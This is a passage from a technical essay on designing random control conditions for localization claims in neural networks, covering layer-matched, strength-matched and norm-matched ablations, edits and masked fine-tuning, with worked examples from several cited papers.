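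The uniform control's low score can also be explained by its layer distribution, since only about 21 of its 100 neurons fall in the 5 important layers. If neurons elsewhere did nothing and effects added up, it would score 21% of 9 points, or 1.9, which is close to the observed score of about 2.

If the layer-matched control gave 3 points instead of 9, the headline gap would still be 9 points, but 8 of them would be due to the specific neurons chosen. Readers cannot distinguish these two cases if a paper reports only the uniform control.

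A measured comparison exists for a vision-language model, a model that takes both images and text. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that respond to frightening scenes and selected 256 of them. Zeroing them lowered the share of fear images that the model recognized by 0.129, which is 9 of the 70 fear images in the test set. Zhou then compared this with four families of control, each with 20 draws:

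| Control family | What it shares with the targeted set | Average distance of effect from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Same-size | Number of neurons | 0.0029 |
| Layer-matched | Number in each layer | 0.0036 |
| Activation-matched | Number in each layer and average activation | 0.0036 |
| Shuffled-label | The whole selection procedure, run on scrambled emotion labels | not given |

The same-size and layer-matched controls both average a quarter of an image or less per draw, so the layer distribution accounts for at most about 5% of the gap between the targeted neurons and same-size random ones. This is good evidence that the effect comes from something about the selected neurons themselves.

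It is weaker evidence about layers in general. Zhou drew the same-size control neurons from the same range of layers as the targets, so those controls included no neurons from the rest of the model. The sets are also tiny, and 256 random neurons out of the model's 530,432 are too few to do visible damage in any of the layers Zhou used. A layer profile can explain part of a gap only if random units in those layers have some effect. It did explain a little of the gap in Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small, where the units were whole attention heads.

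Zhou built the shuffled-label family differently from the other three, by scrambling the emotion labels and repeating the full search, so its neurons were selected without any real signal. Its 95% interval reached furthest from zero of the four families, to 0.0504, compared with 0.0218 for the layer-matched family. This is probably because a search over meaningless labels still favours certain kinds of neuron, perhaps very active or very variable ones, while a random draw does not. The targeted effect of 0.129 was also well beyond this limit.

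### Removing every head in the same layers

Yongzhong Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* pairs the layer-matched control with a second condition that ablates every head in the same layers. One of the models is the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The test measures induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. Each of 2,000 sequences contains a random token A followed by a random token B, then filler, then A again, and the model is correct if its top prediction is B.

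Xu chose six heads because their outputs became varied during training and stayed that way. Two are in layer 1, one is in layer 6 and three are in layer 8.

| Removed heads | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.1% |
| Targeted | 6 | 0.85% |
| Random, same number in each layer | 6 | 10.6% |
| All heads in the three layers | 36 | 0% |

Removing the six targeted heads lowers performance by about 15.3 points, and removing six random heads from the same layers lowers it by 5.5. The ratio is about 2.8, although the paper's text gives about four. The paper has no control drawn from the whole model, so it is unclear how much of the 5.5-point drop is due to the choice of layers. Removing six random heads from anywhere in the model might lower performance by 5 points or not at all.

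The control figure comes from a single draw, and the paper's own tests on other models show that one draw can be misleading. The paper identifies another induction head, not among the targets, in layer 8. A control that takes three of the nine remaining heads in that layer has a one-in-three chance of including it. Induction heads also depend on previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, and the model's strongest is in layer 6. A draw has about a 39% chance of including at least one of these two heads. If this draw did, the 5.5 points overstate the effect of unrelated heads.

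The selection also included three heads that mattered little. Removing any one of them lowered performance by at most 1 point, whereas removing any one of the other three, all in layer 8, lowered it by 5 to 10 points. Comparing those layer 8 heads with random sets of three heads from the same layer would be a sharper test than comparing all six with six random heads.

Removing all the heads in the three layers lowers the test score by 16.1 points. Removing only the targeted heads, a sixth of the total, produces 95% of that drop. Because the targeted ablation is already so close to the maximum damage these layers can do on this test, the gap between targeted and random heads could not be much larger.

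The paper also claims that the condition rules out the hypothesis that the layers matter as a group and the selected heads have no special role. The condition alone can't rule this out, because that hypothesis also predicts 0%. The evidence against it comes from the layer-matched control.

A score of 0% after removing 36 heads could also mean that the model no longer works at all. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* checked for this in a small model trained on children's stories. The task was to recall a code word from earlier in the text, and the targeted set was four of the 16 heads in layer 0, the first layer. The last column shows the general prediction error, where lower is better.

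| Removed heads in layer 0 | Recall accuracy | General error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.71 |
| Four targeted | 0.151 | 1.82 |
| Four others | 0.847 | 1.80 |
| All 16 | 0.129 | 3.96 |

Removing all 16 heads severely damages the model, so its failure at recall is weak evidence by itself. The two middle rows are the strongest evidence in the table, because removing either set of four heads does the same slight damage to general prediction, but only one of the removals destroys recall.

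An all-heads ablation is more informative when it has little effect. In the same small model, removing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 lowered recall only from 0.843 to 0.826. This is strong evidence that the model barely depends on those heads for this task, whichever ones a search method might select.

The layer-matched control can also be too strict, because related units tend to gather in the same layers. In OLMoE, removing four selected induction heads reduced accuracy from 4.8% to 0%, while removing four random heads from the same layers reduced it to 1.3%. The paper's explanation for this small gap is that those layers are full of similar heads, so the control kept removing them too. On ordinary web text, removing the selected heads changed accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing the control heads. This suggests that the selected heads do differ from others in their layers, though it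 does not prove the paper's explanation. A small gap against layer-matched heads can therefore mean either that the selection is poor or that the layer contains many units of the same kind. Testing each control head for the behaviour would help distinguish the two.

### When the claim is about layers

Some researchers will object that layer matching hides a real finding. If a method finds that a behaviour depends on five particular layers, a control confined to those layers will do nearly as much damage as the targeted set, so the method will seem to have failed even though its finding is true. The pruning work lends this objection some support, because Su and colleagues used a fact about layer proportions to build a method that matched or beat several more elaborate ones.

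But the objection is an argument for reporting both nulls. It is not an argument for dropping the layer-matched one. As with Huang's two sets of draws, each comparison tests a different claim:

| Comparison | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Targeted set with uniform draws | The method finds units that matter more than units picked from the whole pool |
| Layer-matched draws with uniform draws | A set with this layer profile matters more than one spread over the pool |
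| Targeted set with layer-matched draws | These units matter more than others in the same layers |

In the invented example, the second comparison gives 7 points and the third gives 2. The researcher has found some important layers and, within them, neurons that are slightly better than average. That is worth publishing, though not under a title about 100 special neurons. It is also useful in practice, because anyone who wants to change the behaviour could work on almost any neurons in those five layers.

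Even the second comparison is an imperfect test of a claim about layers, because the two random sets differ in concentration as well as location. In the example, the layer-matched control removes 20 neurons from each of 5 layers, while the uniform control removes about 4 from each of 24. Units in one layer can compensate for each other, so that removing several together does more harm than the sum of their separate effects. In the small story model, for instance, removing the four heads one at a time lowered recall accuracy by a total of 0.37, while removing them together lowered it by 0.69. A concentrated set might therefore do more damage than a scattered one, whichever layers it is in.

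The remedy is to move the whole profile to randomly chosen layers. The researcher picks 5 of the 24 layers at random, draws 20 random neurons from each, and repeats this many times. If random neurons in the original 5 layers still do more damage than these, the difference is due to location. There are 42,504 ways to choose 5 layers from 24, which gives enough controls, but a method that selects 5 layers out of 6 would have only 6 possible choices.

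A layer-matched control also doesn't test whether the model depends just as much on components outside the targeted layers. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* trained the small story model several times from different random starting points. In one copy, the search method picked four heads in layers 6 and 7. Removing them lowered recall from 0.526 to 0.273, while removing random heads from the same layers left it at 0.518, so the selected heads passed the layer-matched test. However, removing four heads in layer 0, which the search had picked in a different copy, lowered recall to 0.251. This copy therefore depended on layer 0 at least as much as on the selected heads. The paper gives no layer 0 control for this copy, so it is unclear whether those four heads matter specifically or whether removing any four in that layer would have had the same effect.

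## Matching the strength of ablations and direct weight edits

Two sets with the same number of units in every layer can still disturb a model by different amounts. Setting a weight of 0.2 to zero moves it twenty times as far as setting a weight of 0.01 to zero.

For weights, the size of an ablation is the norm (Euclidean length) of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of the zeroed weights. For an MLP neuron, it is the length of the contribution removed from the residual stream, |a_j| × ‖w_j‖, where a_j is the neuron's activation and w_j is its value vector. If two neurons have value vectors of length 0.5, the one with activation 3 contributes 1.5 and the one with activation 0.1 contributes 0.05. Matching the number of units in each layer does not correct for this difference, which is why Hanna and colleagues could suggest that outlier units explained the damage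 in the language-network study.

### Ten bins in every matrix

The pruning control in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* matches the sizes of individual weights. The search method gives each weight w the score −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is the model's loss on a sycophantic answer. The loss is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability. Averaged over 512 examples, the score estimates how much the loss would rise if w were set to zero. The method then protects the 0.005% of weights in each matrix that matter most for ordinary answers, ranks the rest within each matrix, and selects the 1,000 with the highest ranks across the model.

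The control follows four steps:

1. Sort all the weights in a matrix by absolute value and divide them into ten bins of equal size.
2. Count the targeted weights in each bin.
3. Draw the same number of untargeted weights at random from each bin, without replacement.
4. Repeat this for every matrix, then set all 1,000 drawn weights to zero at once.

If a matrix has five targeted weights in its top bin and one in its seventh, the control also has five weights from that matrix's top bin and one from its seventh. The outcome measure is the flip rate, the percentage of questions on which the model gives in to a user who suggests a wrong answer or doubts the right one.

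| Model and form of pressure | Unpruned | Targeted weights zeroed | Random weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, same wording as in the search | 57.4 | 37.5 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, user objects after the answer | 84.7 | 48.6 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, user gives an argument | 89.7 | 55.4 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, same wording as in the search | 51.3 | 29.4 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, user objects after the answer | 38.1 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
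| Qwen2.5-7B, user gives an argument | 72.1 | 45.5 | 72.6 |

The paper tested each model under twelve conditions. The random set never changed the flip rate by more than 0.5 points, while the targeted set lowered it by 17 to 38 points. The drop is therefore very unlikely to be a general effect of zeroing 1,000 weights of roughly this size in these matrices, even though the paper used only one random set per model.

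Matching by matrix probably made little difference. The search method ranks weights within their own matrix, so it takes roughly the same share of every matrix, or about eight weights from each large MLP matrix in Llama-3.1-8B. A plain random draw from the whole model would have had a similar distribution across matrices. Matching by magnitude could have mattered, but it is hard to tell whether it did. The 1,000 weights are about one in every seven million, and a random set that small would probably have had no effect with or without the match. Testing an unmatched random set would have shown whether matching made a difference.

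Ten bins are also coarse for the largest weights. If a matrix's weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the top bin starts at about 1.6σ and its weights have a typical size of 2.1σ. Targeted weights of 4σ would fall in the same bin, and zeroing them would make a change with nearly twice the norm of zeroing their controls. A search for one weight in seven million, using a score that includes the weight itself, could easily favour such extremes. Doubling an effect of almost zero would not close a gap of 20 points, so the conclusion still holds here. In an experiment where the control does some damage, the researcher should split the top bin further, or pair each target with the untargeted weight closest to it in size, and report the norms of both sets.

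Matching also doesn't show whether the selected weights are influential in general. Targeted pruning lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 67.9 to 64.3, while random pruning lowered it to 67.5. Most other scores barely changed, so the damage was mostly to how the model handles claims in its prompt.

### Matching active units

A neuron's or feature's strength depends on the input, so it can't be matched using bins of fixed weights. The usual alternative is nearest-neighbour matching, which pairs each target with the untargeted units most like it. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, used it on physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation such as the one for heat flow. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on each network's last hidden layer. For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of a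 shock wave, they found the feature that tracked it most closely and removed that feature's contribution from the hidden layer.

They compared each target k* with the ten other features that had the lowest values of

|z̄_k − z̄_k*| + | ‖d_k‖ − ‖d_k*‖ |

Here z̄_k is the average activation of feature k, and d_k is its decoder vector, the direction it adds to the hidden layer. In this experiment the autoencoder forces every decoder vector to have length 1, so the second term is always zero and features are matched only by their average activation.

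In an autoencoder without that constraint, the formula would also treat features with equally large contributions as different. A feature with activation 2 and decoder length 0.5 contributes as much as one with activation 1 and length 1, yet the formula gives a distance of 1.5 between them. Matching on the product of activation and length avoids this.

Two features with the same average activation can also differ greatly in strength. Suppose one has an activation of 10 on a tenth of inputs and zero elsewhere, while the other has an activation of 1 on every input. Both average 1, but their root-mean-square activations, which give more weight to large values, are about 3.2 and 1. A good default measure of an ablation's strength is therefore the root-mean-square activation times the length of the output vector. The researcher should also measure the combined change from the whole set, because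 contributions from units in one layer can add up or cancel. Removing two contributions of length 1 changes the residual stream by 2 if they point the same way and by 1.4 if they are at right angles.

Patil and colleagues measured how concentrated each ablation's effect was by finding the smallest share of the space-time grid that contained 80% of the change in output. Multiplying the whole effect by ten leaves that share the same, so this measure doesn't require controls matched on strength. The share does depend on how widely a feature is active, and matching on average activation controls for that poorly.

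The results are also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper defines the difference so that a negative value means the selected feature had a more concentrated effect than its controls. The average difference is negative for two of the six equations (−0.025 and −0.013) and positive for the other four, by up to 0.125, but the paper counts the positive differences as successes. Either the definition has the sign reversed or the selected features usually had less concentrated effects than their controls.

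### When no unit is close enough

Patil and colleagues set no limit on how poor a match could be and always took the ten nearest features. This can fail for the strongest unit in a layer, because every available control is weaker and the mismatch always favours the target. A researcher should fix a tolerance before seeing any results, for example a strength within 10% of the target's. If no unit meets it, there are a few options:

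- **Weaken the targeted ablation.** If the target has a strength of 8 and the best control has 5, removing 62.5% of the target's activation makes the two changes equal. The comparison then concerns a partial ablation.
- **Use several weaker controls.** Their combined change can match the target's, as in the study that added random autoencoder features until the control removed about as much as the targeted ablation. The number of units will differ.
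- **Drop the target.** The researcher removes it from the targeted set as well, repeats the targeted ablation without it, and reports how many targets went this way.

Dropping targets is the simplest option but also the riskiest, since the hardest units to match are often the most influential. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, where they rescaled changes to a model's activations to match the strength of a reference change. A wider search recovered 139 of the 203 attempts that had failed to match, and these generally had larger differences in effect than the cases that had matched at first. Averaging only the initial matches would have made the interventions look more alike than they were.

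### Rescaling a random edit

Some direct edits add a chosen change to the weights instead of setting them to zero. With these edits, a researcher can make the control exactly as large as the targeted edit. This isn't possible in fine-tuning, because training determines the size of the change.

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, edited the columns of weight matrices in attention and MLP blocks. A column is the vector that one input to the matrix adds to its output. For a concept such as astronomy, they estimated a direction u, of length 1, that raises the probability of related words once later layers have processed it. They then changed the selected columns in one of two ways, with α setting the strength:

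- Ablation: w′ = w − α(u · w)u
- Steering: w′ = w + α‖w‖u

A third operation, swapping, ablates one concept and steers towards another.

Repeating an ablation with a random direction gives a control edit much smaller than the targeted one. Ablation changes a column w by a length of α|u · w|, which depends on how much of the column lies along the ablated direction u. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a column's component along a random direction is typically 1/√4096, or 1.6%, of the column's length. If its component along the concept's direction is 10%, the targeted edit is about six times as long as the control.

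To fix this, the researcher draws a random change R for the control columns and rescales it:

Δ_control = R × ‖Δ_target‖ / ‖R‖

The norm of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the random change R by ‖R‖ gives it a norm of 1, and multiplying the result by ‖Δ_target‖ gives it the same norm as the targeted edit.

This matches the total norm but doesn't constrain how it is distributed across columns. If the targeted edit changes two columns by norms of 3 and 4, its total norm is 5, and a control that changes one column by 5 and the other by 0 would match it. Per-column matching applies the formula to each pair of columns separately, so the control also changes its columns by 3 and 4. The total norms then match too, because the square of the total norm is the sum of the squared column norms.

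The distribution matters because the effect of changing a column depends on the activation that multiplies it. The matrix's output changes by the sum of f_j Δ_j, where f_j is the activation for column j and Δ_j is the change to that column. If a column's activation is near zero, changing the column has almost no effect, even if the change is large.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much distribution matters in a related setting. They changed activations at several token positions to shift a model between *himself* and *herself*, using alternative ways to compute the same autoencoder features. On 24 inputs, changes with the same total norm as the reference differed from it in effect by an average of 0.085 logits (a logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities). Matching the norm at each position cut this difference to 0.012. The changes pointed in nearly the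 same direction and differed mainly in how their norm was distributed over the positions. On one test of verb agreement, however, per-position matching gave a slightly larger average difference than matching the total norm.

### What the DV-Lens control tested

Cui and colleagues matched both norms. They replaced each selected column with an unselected one from the same matrix whose length ranked within 5% of the original's, or the closest available in rank if there was none. They then drew a random direction, rescaled it to match the targeted edit's norm in each column and in total, and discarded any case in which the norms still differed by more than 2.5%.

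The comparison covered 21 models and ten factual concepts, with edits to between 0.05% and 5% of columns. An ablation counted as successful if the correct answer disappeared from the model's continuation, and steering or swapping counted as successful if the intended new answer appeared. The average success rate was 30.82% for targeted edits and 3.13% for the control, which used a single random draw. When attention and MLP matrices were edited together, the rates were 49.49% and 3.27%.

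The size of the weight change can't explain a tenfold difference. But the control changes the columns and the direction at the same time, so the gap does not show how much the choice of columns matters. A random direction has almost no component along the concept's direction, and an edit of that kind would probably fail in any columns, including the selected ones. Separating the two explanations takes two more controls:

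| Columns | Direction | What a comparison with the targeted edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Concept's | The choice of columns |
| Selected | Random | The choice of direction |

Pushing random columns towards "biology" would be the proper control for a localization claim. If this changed the answer nearly as often as pushing the selected columns, most of the effect would come from the direction of the push rather than the choice of columns.

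Even that control would also need to account for activations. Cui and colleagues rank columns by scores that include the activation multiplying each column, so the selected columns tend to have active inputs, but their control columns are matched only on length. Two edits with equal weight norms can therefore change the matrix's output by different amounts, and the control edit probably changes it less. Matching |f_j| × ‖Δ_j‖ on neutral text would fix this.

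### Rounding and the realized norm

Rounding can break an exact match when the edited weights are stored. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Near a weight of 0.02, the available values are about 0.00012 apart. Adding 0.00005 has no effect, because the result rounds back to the original weight. If the edit adds 0.00007, the result rounds up to the next value, so the actual change is 74% larger than intended.

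Rounding can affect the targeted edit and the control differently. An edit that concentrates its norm in a few entries makes large changes, which rounding barely alters. A random direction spreads the same norm over thousands of entries, so rounding may erase many of its changes and enlarge others. The two edits then have different actual norms despite having the same nominal norm. The problem is worst for weak edits, where a small mismatch also matters most.

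The researcher should therefore check the realized norm by saving a copy of the original weights, applying the edit in the format the model will use, subtracting the original from the stored result in higher precision, and computing the norm of the difference, in total and for each column. A tolerance such as 2.5% is useful only if it applies to this realized norm. Zhang and colleagues checked their activation changes in this way, using the values the model ran on. They excluded out-of-tolerance cases from the matched comparison but still counted them as attempts.

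If an edit fails the check, the researcher can store the edited matrices in 32-bit format for both the targeted and the control runs. Rescaling the random edit and measuring again also often works, but not if the edit is so small that most of its entries are lost to rounding.

### When matching removes the effect

A control can be matched too closely. Suppose a search method picks the 1,000 largest weights in a model, and zeroing them destroys a behaviour. Zeroing control weights of almost the same magnitude will do nearly as much damage, so the gap will be close to zero. The behaviour still depends on those large weights, and the matched comparison shows only that the method has found nothing beyond their magnitude.

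The sycophancy search selects weights partly by size, because its score multiplies a weight by its gradient. Matching the controls on magnitude holds weight size roughly constant and tests what the gradient adds. Over-matching usually makes a real effect look smaller, so it doesn't undermine a result that survives it, as this one did. But it can produce a null result that is misread as evidence that the targeted units don't matter. Also reporting a control matched only on layers guards against this. If the targeted set beats the layer-matched control but ties with the strength-matched one, the method has found influential units, but size explains their influence.

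The data used for matching can cause the same problem. A neuron that produces sycophantic answers may be very active on sycophantic prompts for that reason. Matching on its activation on those prompts would select control neurons that also respond to them and might also produce sycophantic answers. Matching on activation on unrelated text controls for general activity without controlling for activity specific to the behaviour.

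The most extreme option is to match the effect on the model's output. Zhang and colleagues rescaled their activation changes until they shifted the model's next-token probabilities by the same overall amount as the reference, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. On 304 new verb-agreement inputs, this cut the average difference in effect from 0.181 logits under total-norm matching to 0.021. But the next-token probabilities include those of the two answers used to define the effect, so matching them partly equalizes the outcome being compared. Leaving the two answer tokens out of the match gave a difference of 0.029 logits, which suggests that they accounted for little of the improvement on that task. On the *himself*/*herself* task, leaving them out made the difference in effect larger than it was with no rescaling.

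Matching a random control to the targeted edit by output change is appropriate for testing specificity, which is whether the targeted edit affects the behaviour more than a random edit that causes the same overall disturbance. It is the wrong match for testing whether the targeted units are unusually influential, because a random edit might need fifty times the norm to change the output equally, and the comparison would hide that difference.

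## Matching the update norm when the subset is trained

Cui and colleagues could rescale each random edit to match its target's norm, but in masked fine-tuning the norm depends on how training goes. Two equal-sized sets of weights trained on the same data, with the same learning rate and number of steps, usually end at different distances from their starting values.

### Why equal-sized sets move different distances

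In plain gradient descent, each step changes a trainable weight by −η times its gradient, where η is the learning rate. Let g be the gradient over all eligible weights and S the trainable set. The length of one step is

η × √(Σ g_i²), summed over the weights i in S

A uniform random subset containing a fraction p of the weights includes each weight with probability p, so its expected squared gradient norm is p‖g‖². Its step is therefore about √p times as long as a step that trains all the weights, or about one tenth as long for a random 1%.

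Suppose the 1% of weights with the largest gradients account for half of ‖g‖². Their step has length η√0.5‖g‖, compared with η√0.01‖g‖ for a random 1%, so it is √50, or about 7, times as long. For a small step, the training loss falls by roughly η times the sum of the squared gradients over the trained weights, so it falls about 50 times as much for the targeted set. This is because the targeted set moves about 7 times as far, and each unit of distance lowers the loss about 7 times as much. Lengthening the random step to match the targeted one removes only the difference in distance.

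Gradients can be concentrated enough for this to matter. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, ranked the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by their diagonal Fisher values, which measure how strongly a small change in each weight alters the probabilities of the model's own responses. Before training, the top 1% by this ranking contained 47.4% of the weights with the top 1% of gradients for a mathematics task. A random 1% would contain 1% of them. The Fisher value does not depend on the task's reward, but the paper proves that it limits the expected gradient g_i:

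|g_i| ≤ (a scale set by the training objective) × √F_i

where F_i is the weight's Fisher value. A method that selects sensitive weights will therefore tend to select weights that can take long steps, even if it never looks at the training objective.

Most fine-tuning uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which changes the calculation. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's typical size, so weights with large and small gradients take steps of similar length. In an idealized version, every trainable weight moves by exactly η at each step, either up or down. The distance that k weights travel in T steps then depends on how often they change direction:

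- If every weight always moves the same way, each one travels ηT and the update norm is ηT√k.
- If the directions are random from step to step, each weight ends about η√T from its start and the update norm is about η√T√k.

With 10,000 weights, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 500 steps, these norms are 0.5 and about 0.022. Two sets of the same size, trained with the same recipe, can therefore differ 22-fold in how far they move. Even a slight consistency in direction increases the norm substantially. If each weight moves in its preferred direction on 55% of steps, the norm is about 0.055, two and a half times the random value.

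These figures assume a constant learning rate, no weight decay, no gradient clipping and gradients that are never zero or near zero. Adam steps are often shorter than η because momentum averages out gradients that keep changing sign. But momentum also makes successive steps more alike, and over many steps the two effects roughly cancel. A weight whose gradient is always zero, such as an output weight of a silent neuron, doesn't move.

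Under Adam, a targeted set moves farther than a random one mainly when the training data push its weights in consistent directions. This might well happen to units that produce the behaviour, but it might also happen to units that control something easier to learn, such as the format of the answer.

Rounding can add a further difference. In bfloat16, a step of 10⁻⁵ is too small to change a weight near 0.02 but large enough to change one near 0.001. A targeted set of large weights could therefore stay at its initial values while a control set of small weights trained normally. Keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights during training avoids this.

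### Random masks need higher learning rates

In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) showed that the learning rate caused much of the poor performance seen when training only a random subset of weights, which researchers had long treated as a weak baseline. They drew random masks over the query and value matrices of each attention layer in three OPT models and trained only the unmasked weights on 1,000 examples from each of 11 language datasets. For each mask size and dataset, they tried six learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹.

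In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) extended the experiment to reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. They also searched for the best learning rate at each mask size. The table shows the rates from both papers and Xu and Zhang's average score on their largest model.

| Share of weights trained | OPT-13b, average score | OPT-13b, most common best rate | Qwen2.5-1.5B, rate used |
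|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.82 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 75.91 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 75.83 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 0.01% | 76.06 | 10⁻² | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.001% | 75.15 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

Training a random 0.001% of OPT-13b's weights, about 130,000, lowered its score by less than a point compared with training all of them. The random masks might have scored higher with a larger learning rate, because on 9 of the 11 datasets the best rate was the highest one Xu and Zhang tried. Smaller models lost more. At the same share, OPT-1.3b fell from 70.16 to 66.68 and OPT-125m from 62.36 to 57.03.

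A rough calculation explains why the learning rate rises. To change an output by a fixed amount c, the trainable weights must move at least c/‖h_S‖, where h_S is the part of the output's gradient that falls on them. For a random fraction p, ‖h_S‖ is about √p times the full gradient norm, so the distance grows as 1/√p. That distance is also spread over fewer weights, so each one must move in proportion to 1/p. Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate η per step, so η must also grow as 1/p. The OPT-13b column follows this closely, with a tenfold higher rate for each tenfold cut in trainable weights. In the Qwen column, the rate rises more slowly below 0.1%.

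Xu and Zhang measured the distances and found that sparser masks ended farther from the starting weights, even though fewer weights had moved. When they trained for longer at low learning rates, accuracy kept rising, so the low rates had failed because training was unfinished. High rates did not make sparse masks diverge, because the loss surface has less curvature with fewer trainable weights. The same rates made other fine-tuning methods diverge quickly.

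The arrangement of the weights also mattered. When Xu and Zhang trained whole columns of each matrix instead of scattered weights, again with a rate tuned for each size, OPT-13b averaged 71.47 at 0.001%, compared with 75.15 for scattered weights. A targeted set made of whole columns or rows, like the one in *A Few Bad Neurons*, therefore needs a control with the same structure, because scattered weights would be harder to beat for reasons unrelated to where the behaviour is.

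### Does the choice of weights matter at all?

Adewuyi and colleagues trained 20 random masks, each covering 1% of a model's weights, with almost no overlap between any two. Nearly all of them matched or exceeded full training. If that holds for a given task, success in training a targeted 1% is no evidence that the behaviour is located there, because almost any 1% would have succeeded.

Adewuyi and colleagues also conclude that performance depends mainly on how many weights are trainable, not on which ones, but their experiments support this less well. They did not test a mask chosen by a scoring method, and at the 1% budget random masks beat masks confined to the first or last layer in every case, which suggests that location matters. Performance also collapsed at budgets below about 0.01%, and training broke down more often with random masks than with full training.

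In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical version of the claim. They hypothesize that training any sufficiently wide slice of a pretrained network alone can improve performance on a new task. A slice is a block of neighbouring rows or columns in one weight matrix. They argue that slices of the same matrix have similar strength, and that pretrained features already contain most of what a new task needs. In RoBERTa-base, a small language model, the slices they compared had nearly identical eigenvalue spectra.

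This doesn't show that all slices are equally good. Kowsher and colleagues call a slice a winner if its gradient is not zero and training it lowers the loss, so a slice with a seventh of another's gradient would still qualify. Their evidence about spectra compares slices within a matrix, so it doesn't show how much layers differ. Their fine-tuning method moves to a new slice every 500 steps, typically 5 to 10 times in a run, so its results can't be attributed to any single random slice.

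Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng found that it did matter which weights were trained. They trained the weights with the highest initial Fisher values, again by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Training 0.1% of the weights recovered 85.21% of the improvement from full training, and 5% recovered 98.82%. At every size, these masks did substantially better than two random masks of equal size, averaged over four training seeds. This seems to conflict with the success of random masks in the study by Adewuyi and colleagues, although the models and training set-ups differ. Sweeping the learning rate for both kinds of mask in one model, and reporting the update norms, would help to reconcile the results. The Fisher bound is a particular reason to report the norms, though it applies to gradients at a single point in training and not to the total distance the weights move.

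### Tuning only one side of the comparison

A learning rate chosen for the targeted set can be far too low for the control. In the earlier example, where the targeted 1% holds half of the squared gradient, a random 1% would need to move about seven times as far to produce the same change. The invented results below illustrate the effect of this, with improvements on the target behaviour given in points.

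| Learning rate | Targeted set | Random set |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 12 | 3 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 15 | 9 |
| 10⁻³ | 6 | 13 |

A researcher who tunes the learning rate on the targeted set will choose 10⁻⁴ and report a gap of 6 points. The gap is 2 points when each set is trained at its own best rate. Tuning on the random set instead would lead the researcher to choose 10⁻³, where the random set scores 7 points higher, and to reach the opposite conclusion.

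*Source-Prior-Driven Selective Adaptation for Efficient Diffusion Model Finetuning* (2026), which compares a learned mask with random masks of equal size in an image generator, includes a check that its own method's result holds over a range of learning rates. A localization claim also needs this sweep for the random masks, because their best rate may lie outside the range that suits the targeted set.

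Tuning every random draw separately would take a lot of compute, and picking the best of several rates for each draw would inflate the control's results. It takes less compute to tune the rate on a few pilot draws, using validation data, and then fix it for all the others. Both sets should get the same grid of rates and the same number of trials. If the best rate is at the edge of the grid, as it often was for Xu and Zhang's sparsest masks, the grid needs extending.

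### Six ways to compare the sets

Tuning each set separately makes the comparison fairer, but the update norms can still differ. Several other rules test different claims.

| Rule | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same recipe for both sets | Whether the selection helps under this recipe | The recipe may suit one set better |
| Learning rate tuned for each set | Whether the targeted set does better when both train well | The norms can still differ |
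| Stop at a set norm | Which set has more effect after moving the same distance | The sets see different amounts of data |
| Limit the norm during training | What each set can achieve within a fixed distance | One set may never reach the limit |
| Rescale after training | Which learned change has more effect at equal length | Training might never have produced the rescaled weights |
| Equal retained capability | Which set changes the behaviour more for the same side effects | The result depends on the capability tests |

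To stop at a fixed norm r, the researcher measures the distance from the starting weights after each step and ends training when it reaches r. With the idealized Adam numbers above, a set of weights that always moves in the same direction reaches a norm of 0.1 after 100 steps, while one that moves at random takes 10,000 steps and so trains on a hundred times as much data. Choosing a norm that both sets reach early limits this difference, and saving regular checkpoints lets the researcher choose the norm without retraining.

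A norm limit keeps the number of steps equal. After each step, the software computes the total change Δ so far, and if it is longer than r it shortens it:

Δ ← Δ × r/‖Δ‖

Training then continues from the shortened change. This method, called projection onto a ball of radius r, gives both sets the same maximum distance from their starting weights. Their norms match only if both sets reach that limit, so r should be smaller than the norm either set would reach without the limit. The optimizer's running averages still reflect the steps before shortening, which can make training behave oddly once the limit takes effect.

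Rescaling the change after training takes the least compute. The researcher multiplies the finished change Δ by r/‖Δ‖ and adds the result to the starting weights. It is usually safer to shrink the longer change to the length of the shorter one than to stretch the shorter one, because stretching moves the weights farther than training took them.

To match retained capability, the researcher saves checkpoints from both runs and compares those at which capability has fallen by the same amount, for example one point on a general knowledge test. This ignores how far the weights have moved. It suits a claim that training the targeted set changes the behaviour with fewer side effects, which is often what someone who wants to change the behaviour cares about. It is a poor test of where the behaviour is located, because a set could do better simply because its weights have little to do with the chosen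 capability tests.

### Total and per-layer norms

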